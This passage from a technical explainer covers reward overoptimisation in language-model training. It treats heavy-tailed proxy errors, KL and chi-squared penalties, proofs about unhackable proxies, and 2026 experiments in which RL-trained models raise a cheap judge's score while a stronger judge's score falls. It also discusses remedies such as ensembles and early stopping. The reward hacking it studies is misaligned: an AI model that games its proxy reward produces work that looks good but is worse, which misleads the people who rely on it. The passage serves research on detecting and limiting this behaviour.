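At low scores, the heavy-tailed proxy predicts true value better than the normal one, because most of its errors are small. But its errors sometimes reach 8, which true values practically never do, so a very high score is almost all error. Among 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring one has an expected true value of about 0.35 with the heavy-tailed proxy and 1.62 with the normal one. Among 100,000 answers, the expected values are about 0.07 and 2.20.

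*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the true value. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of answers above it returns to the average of all answers if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value. It grows without bound if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit.

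In the example, heavy tails erase the gain but do not make the selected answers worse than average. The selected answers become worse than average if large overestimates occur mainly on poor answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the reward model's training data, and at those lengths extra length no longer helps.

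Even light-tailed errors can limit how much selecting on a proxy raises the true value, if the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for answers whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre answers in between. The proxy is right on average at every true value, but almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. By their formulas it tends to 1, because an answer at the top of the mediocre range needs a smaller error to reach a high score. This still supports their main point that stricter selection can't raise the true value indefinitely.

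### What a penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty is meant to keep the language model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. This works when the errors are light-tailed and independent. In the example with normal errors, optimising with penalty weight w raises the average score by 4/w and the average true value by 1/w. The true value therefore rises by only a quarter as much as the score, but weakening the penalty always increases it further.

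This link fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can then get a very high average score while staying very close to the original model. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers has a score of 10,000 because of an error, and the new model gives such answers one time in 1,000. The average score rises by about 10, although 99.9% of the answers are as good or bad as before. The KL is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL would allow a rise of at most 0.11 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some model reaches any given average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, but training need not find such a model.

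A different penalty can penalise this trick more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in probability. In the example, raising the answer's probability a thousandfold gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1.0, three times that of choosing the better of two answers. Under KL, the ratio was only about one thirtieth. Capping the score is another remedy, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can distort the goal if the true reward has heavy tails, as financial returns do.

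Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models but found no clear ones. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 ordinary answers were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL of about 13, the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. They suspect that the decline measured by Gao and colleagues comes from errors that depend on the true value, a problem the KL penalty may not solve.

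In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty also failed to raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only stopped the language model earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

No penalty removes the problem completely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that useful simplified proxies generally fail this requirement when all randomised policies are allowed. An unhackable proxy is possible if the set of policies is limited.

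### Measurements from 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models to find out how far optimisation can go with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

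They also proved an upper limit on the true gain. If the true values of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain KL, the data set the limit and further optimisation can't raise it. The limit grows very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

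The experiments also showed this slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

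The theory suggests that the KL limit should grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, this means that the number of answers worth sampling grows roughly in proportion to M, so the search should be less thorough when the proxy is fitted to little data.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline after the peak in a reinforcement-learning experiment. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive AI judge, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, marked answers to a separate set of questions.

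When a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. A constant bias towards strictness or generosity can't explain why one judge's score rose while the other's fell, but the stronger judge could still have errors that change as the answers change.

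Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the decline by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores on the science questions. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size (parameters) | Peak, all criteria | Late, all criteria | Late, about 30% left out | Late, about 50% left out |
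|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Leaving out criteria helped at every size, but late scores were still far below the peaks. Checking with the stronger judge and stopping near step 200 would have worked better than either version of the method.

### Stopping, combining and relabelling

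Early stopping only works if someone measures the true objective during training, because the proxy score keeps rising and can't be used to tell when to stop. In the 600-step runs, measuring the true objective every 20 steps took about 30 checks.

Ensembles combine several reward models so that no single model's errors decide the result. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If four models each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.76. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, the average reaches only 0.53. Like the molecule predictors, reward models fitted to similar data are likely to share many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), which Aouad and colleagues cite, concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

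Other methods adjust how the user picks from the n answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a pessimistic rule with a single reward model, without retraining it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects accordingly.

Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, much as retraining on experts' judgements did for the molecule predictors. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If developers split a run of total distance d into k equal parts and fit a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

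β · d · ln k

With the earlier constants, one new reward model halfway through would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 3.0. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for large k, because its predicted score would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated labelling.

The choice of answers to label also matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical case for training a policy to find the reward model's largest errors and collecting human judgements on those answers. Developers can also correct the old proxy instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that learning a correction to a hand-written reward took fewer human preferences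 than learning a new one from scratch.

### A student doctor and an experienced one

Proxy data can also reduce the number of true labels that training needs. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, stated four conditions under which this provably happens. They imagine plentiful advice from student doctors and a little from an experienced doctor, whose advice is the true objective. The conditions are:

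1. **Same groups.** The student gives two patients the same advice exactly when the experienced doctor does, although the advice itself may differ between the two doctors.
2. **Enough range.** Everything the experienced doctor might recommend is something the student recommends to somebody.
3. **Few dimensions.** A small number of quantities, D, is enough to describe all the advice.
4. **No sudden jumps.** If the student treats two patients similarly, the experienced doctor's advice for them doesn't differ wildly.

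The student can therefore be wrong about every patient and still be useful. If the student always recommends painkillers for one group of patients and the doctor always orders a blood test for them, a few examples from the doctor are enough to learn how to correct the student's advice. But if the student also recommends painkillers to patients who need only rest, the first condition fails, and no correction based on the student's advice alone can separate the two groups. The ratings from the colleague who didn't know the reactor temperature have the same problem, because she gives one answer for a catalyst where two are needed.

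In the first stage of training, the language model learns from the proxy data how to group prompts and how to turn each group into answers. In the second, developers freeze the parts that do this and use the true data to train only a small adapter that translates between them.

For a target error ε, the number of true comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' bound grows roughly as (1/ε)^(D+2). Without proxy data, D is replaced by the much larger number of dimensions needed to describe the prompts. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many comparisons when D = 3 and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many with 100 dimensions. The bound is far too loose for planning a project. Even with D = 2, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, it gives about 2.7 billion comparisons. It also assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly, and the 2024 version of the paper includes no experiments.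 The conditions are more useful for choosing raters. Zhu and colleagues expect medical students to meet them more often than crowd workers without medical training.

### What changes when the search includes true tests

A chemist who tests designs one at a time is much better protected against overoptimisation than a developer who trains a model with reinforcement learning. She keeps the best design she has tested, so a misleading score can waste runs but can't make her result worse. In reinforcement learning, each update replaces the previous model, so developers who don't save and check earlier versions end up with whatever the last step produced.

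True tests also remove most of the damage from heavy-tailed errors. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the top scorer under such errors has an expected true value of about 0.35. If the chemist tests the ten highest scorers and keeps the best, the expected value rises to roughly 2.3, not far below the 2.68 with normal errors. Errors that tend to raise the scores of poor designs are more dangerous, as in the side-reaction example.

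The amount of optimisation differs too. Choosing from a pool of 300 recipes applies no more optimisation pressure than best-of-300 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 4.7. Reinforcement learning can optimise much more strongly and, like a molecule generator, can create outputs unlike any in the proxy's data.

The positions of the peaks don't apply to other search methods, since even best-of-n and reinforcement learning peak at different distances with the same reward model. The amount of data probably still matters, so a predictor fitted to 50 results can support only a limited search before it needs new measurements.
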